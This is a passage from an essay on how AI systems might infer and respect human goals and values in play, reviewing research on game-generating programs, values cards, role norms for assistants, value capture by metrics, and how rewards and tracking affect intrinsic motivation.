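A robot that infers goals from a fixed list will miss any game that isn't on it. One remedy is a language that can describe games nobody anticipated. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After removing duplicates and unclear entries, the researchers translated the remaining 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what counts as playing and how to score it, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. One rule is to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

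An interpreter then reads a record of what the player did and awards points. Because it checks the order of events, it can apply many of the rules that a reward with no memory cannot. A crossword program could give the woman a point for each answer she enters before looking at the solution, and nothing for answers a helper fills in.

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that invents games. It described each game's program by 89 features, such as its size and how far its parts depend on each other. The model learned to score the human games above scrambled copies of them. It then changed programs at random, keeping a new one if it scored higher than the best game of its kind so far or was the first of its kind. This stopped the search from filling up with versions of throwing a ball into a bin.

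A hundred people rated a sample of the model's games alongside human games, without knowing which were which. When the model's games were of the same kinds as human ones, their ratings did not differ significantly for fun, creativity or any of five other qualities, although the raters often disagreed with each other, so the study could have missed a small difference. The model's games of kinds that no participant had invented scored about 1 point lower than human games for fun, on a five-point scale, and 1.4 points lower for seeming human.

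People tended to find the games that the model scored highly more fun but less creative. A model trained on typical games probably favours them, and people's games often aren't typical. Half of the 126 building blocks in the human programs appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Such a model might well give that goal a low score.

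They suggest using the programs to infer people's goals, though they haven't tested this. Doing so could greatly change what the analyst infers about the hopping child. When the analyst treated 1,000 playful patterns as equally likely, seeing one spiral made the game 53 times as likely as the key alone. If a model of human games gave that spiral a probability of 1 in 50 among playful goals, the game would be about 1,050 times as likely.

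However, the points in a game don't measure what the game is worth to the player. Even a perfect scoring program for Bag on Your Head wouldn't show why people play it. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that there is an obvious way to write a program for abstract goals, such as doing well at school. A program could easily check whether someone ate between dawn and sunset during a fast, but one that measured devotion would be much harder to write.

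### Asking people for their reasons

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, record reasons directly. They adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to be a good place for an intimate talk, but only the second expresses something they care about for its own sake. The method has four steps:

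1. A chatbot asks a person what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation. If the answer is a slogan, it asks about choices they have made or people they admire.
2. The chatbot leaves out considerations that are only means to an end and writes the rest on a "values card", which the person can edit.
3. A language model writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether each person became wiser.
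4. If most agree, the researchers link the two cards for that kind of situation. An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages then finds the values that come out on top.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three questions, about abortion, the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and a ten-year-old who spends all his time at his computer instead of doing homework. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a map of 85 values with 100 links, and 89 per cent of participants thought their value had been placed fairly. The question about the boy comes closest to play, but it is about how to make him behave, not what he gets out of the computer.

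This method could help the minority who want to carry the lamp on foot. Pooled ratings don't reflect how much they care, but under this method their reason could win if other people agreed that someone who came to see it had learned something. In the abortion scenario, the researchers tracked the value that women who had considered an abortion gave most often. As more people took part, it rose to the top under the method's ranking but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. This result covers only one value in one scenario.

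The stories are a weak point, because Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the outcome. A model could write a moving story about a villager who learns to love the walk, and another about one who learns to let the van take the lamp and spends the evening with her grandchildren.

The test for a value may also exclude light-hearted play. A card should name something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", which fits a pilgrim's reasons better than those of friends who say their game is just a laugh. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should be fun", a statement from an earlier public consultation, among comments that may not be values. That statement is vague, but a method that screened out fun would omit much of what people value in play.

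### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call methods like this "thick models of value". Such models include assumptions about what counts as a value or a social norm, but not about which values people should hold. A list of preferences can't show which choices reflect values, because someone who puts work before friends looks the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure. Written instructions such as "be helpful" give an AI system more information, but it still has to guess what helping means in each case.

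The paper describes several ways to add structure. A model can restrict what a value may be about, as the values cards do, or require a link to something people practise. It can also test whether a value remains useful across many situations, or whether people would see it as an improvement on another value. One technique searches collective behaviour for norms that individual desires don't explain, and might identify the forty families' lamp procession as a custom.

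Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on their map to later work. The Meaning Alignment Institute, to which several contributors to both papers belong, has since released a small language model that marks which parts of its answers reflect which values (Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, 2024). One example, about extreme sports, marks the value of feeling "fully alive and present in the moment", which a climber might recognise. But the training conversations were synthetic, so they are not evidence of what climbers value, and the institute published no paper testing the model.

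### Giving the assistant a role

A different response is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and revise them with experience, circumstances and company. When a person's preferences conflict or change, an assistant needs a standard from outside those preferences to decide which to serve. They conclude that an assistant should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should agree on.

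In their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants. It lets that person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values too. If someone must choose between things that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the options but doesn't "try to optimize that person's life".

A defender of preferences can reply that sufficiently detailed preferences already cover all this. People can have preferences about a whole course of events, such as finishing a crossword alone after one hint. They can prefer to follow a custom because others follow it, or for a particular reason. An assistant that holds back can also satisfy a preference, if the person wants it to hold back.

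Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences over histories can express more, but point out that this makes them harder to learn. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may want exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. Both explanations fit, but the second doesn't help an assistant decide what to buy them next week. The defender is therefore right about what preferences can describe, but hasn't shown how an assistant could learn them.

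A norm can help when the assistant's estimates are poor. The crossword robot that estimated a 1 in 20 chance that the woman likes solving would fill in the grid without asking. Suppose a norm requires it to ask before finishing anything a person has started. The table shows the total gain for 100 people, using the same values as before.

| People who like solving | Fill in the grid | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
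| 5 in 100 | 450 | 425 |
| 30 in 100 | 200 | 300 |

Following the norm loses 25 if the robot's estimate is right and gains 100 if the true number is 30. But a robot that maximises preferences could adopt the same policy. If it thought the two rows equally likely, it would expect an average of 325 from filling in the grids and 362.5 from asking.

The two views differ more clearly when a person has no ranking to discover. A woman may be unable to decide between walking in the procession and sitting with a sick friend. If she valued the two equally, a free taxi to the friend's house would settle it. If she still can't decide when offered one, she neither prefers one option nor values them equally, and no single pair of numbers describes her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences. An assistant that assigned numbers anyway would choose for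 her, while one that followed their norms would leave the choice to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that norms don't remove the need to learn what people want. The robot still has to find out whether this person would like a hint. Norms can also be bad for play. If the people who set them thought idleness was shameful, they might decide that a good assistant fills every free evening with something useful.

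### When a measure changes what people want

Even a good measure of play could do harm if people started to pursue the measure instead of the play. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a simple version of a value, often a number, can replace the richer value a person started with. One of his relatives went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily targets.

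An economist who watched these friends would infer that they valued steps more than opera or a long dinner, and by then this might be true. Value capture therefore differs from omission, undervaluation and misattribution, because the measure can become accurate by changing what people value. Comparing it with their later choices would then reveal no error.

Nguyen argues that people do better when they adjust their values to their own experience, and that standard measures discourage them from doing so. When he started rock climbing, he tried to move up the usual scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to move with control, and came home restored. An analyst who looked only at the grades of his climbs might have recorded this change as a decline.

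Whole governments can be captured by a metric too. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its compilers published long warnings about how much the ranking left out, but governments largely ignored them and competed for a higher place, though no reward depended on it. An official who had to raise a festival attendance figure might likewise split one good festival into three dull ones.

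Nguyen objects to only some uses of numbers. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and stop if they don't. Counting becomes value capture when they judge by the step count instead of by how they feel.

### Rewards, tracking and fun

Experiments support part of this worry. In the early studies that *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes, psychologists rewarded people for things they already liked doing, such as solving puzzles or drawing. Once the rewards stopped, these people did less of the activity than people who had never been rewarded. The rewards seemed to have crowded out their intrinsic motivation, which is the willingness to do an activity for its own sake. Later reviews combined 124 and 128 studies, nearly all of them on similarly simple tasks, so they are a fairly good guide to casual play but a poor one to most jobs.

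The type of reward matters. According to a meta-analysis summarised in *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?*, praise can increase intrinsic motivation and unexpected rewards have no effect. Most other rewards led people to choose to do less of the activity afterwards, but the effects on self-reported interest were much weaker. A surprise prize for the best lantern would therefore probably do little harm to a procession, while promising to pay people for each lap of the temple might harm it.

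The villagers may not foresee this. In several experiments in *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives*, people predicted that a reward would greatly increase their motivation. The actual increase was far smaller, and sometimes motivation fell slightly.

Counting can have a similar effect without any reward. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin in which people coloured, read or walked. Those whose output was tracked did more but sometimes enjoyed it less, and they did less once the tracking stopped. Etkin's explanation, quoted by Augustin in *Research Design Connection*, is that attention to output makes a pleasant activity feel more like work. An organiser who looked only at the count would see the rise in output and miss any loss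 of enjoyment.

Tracking can still help people who mainly want the result, and other studies have found that it encourages exercise. The danger is probably greater for activities people do for fun, though none of these experiments involved a festival or a religious rite.

The harm seems to come from giving people a target or drawing their attention to a count, so researchers can reduce it without giving up measurement. For example, they could interview a small sample after a festival and hide running totals from participants. Edelman and colleagues make a riskier proposal, that AI intermediaries pay companies according to how much they contribute to their customers' flourishing. This would give companies a reason to care about more than clicks, but also to push customers towards whatever the intermediary can measure.

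### Protecting time without scoring it

A planner can protect the conditions an activity needs instead of giving people a target. The four friends who play cards on Thursdays need a table and the same free evening. A scheduling assistant could arrange everything else around that evening without trying to improve the game or knowing how much of its value comes from the company and how much from the pot.

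Someone still has to decide whether the evening is worth protecting. If it is worth 10 to each friend, or 40 in total, keeping it free makes sense when the alternative is 25 in extra pay but not when it is 60. The friends don't need to calculate the 40, only to judge whether the game is worth more than the 25 they would give up. If they keep the evening free knowing they will lose 25, an analyst learns that it is worth at least that much to them, which gives some protection against undervaluing it. The Mexican towns' saints' days don't provide such a minimum, because the towns couldn't see how much income they were losing.

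Protected time must also leave people free to do something else, since a compulsory procession may be worth less to those who would have come anyway.

The kind of protection also matters. Shorter working hours leave time for games nobody has invented yet, but they don't ensure that friends are free at the same time. A common day off does, though it disadvantages people whom that day doesn't suit.
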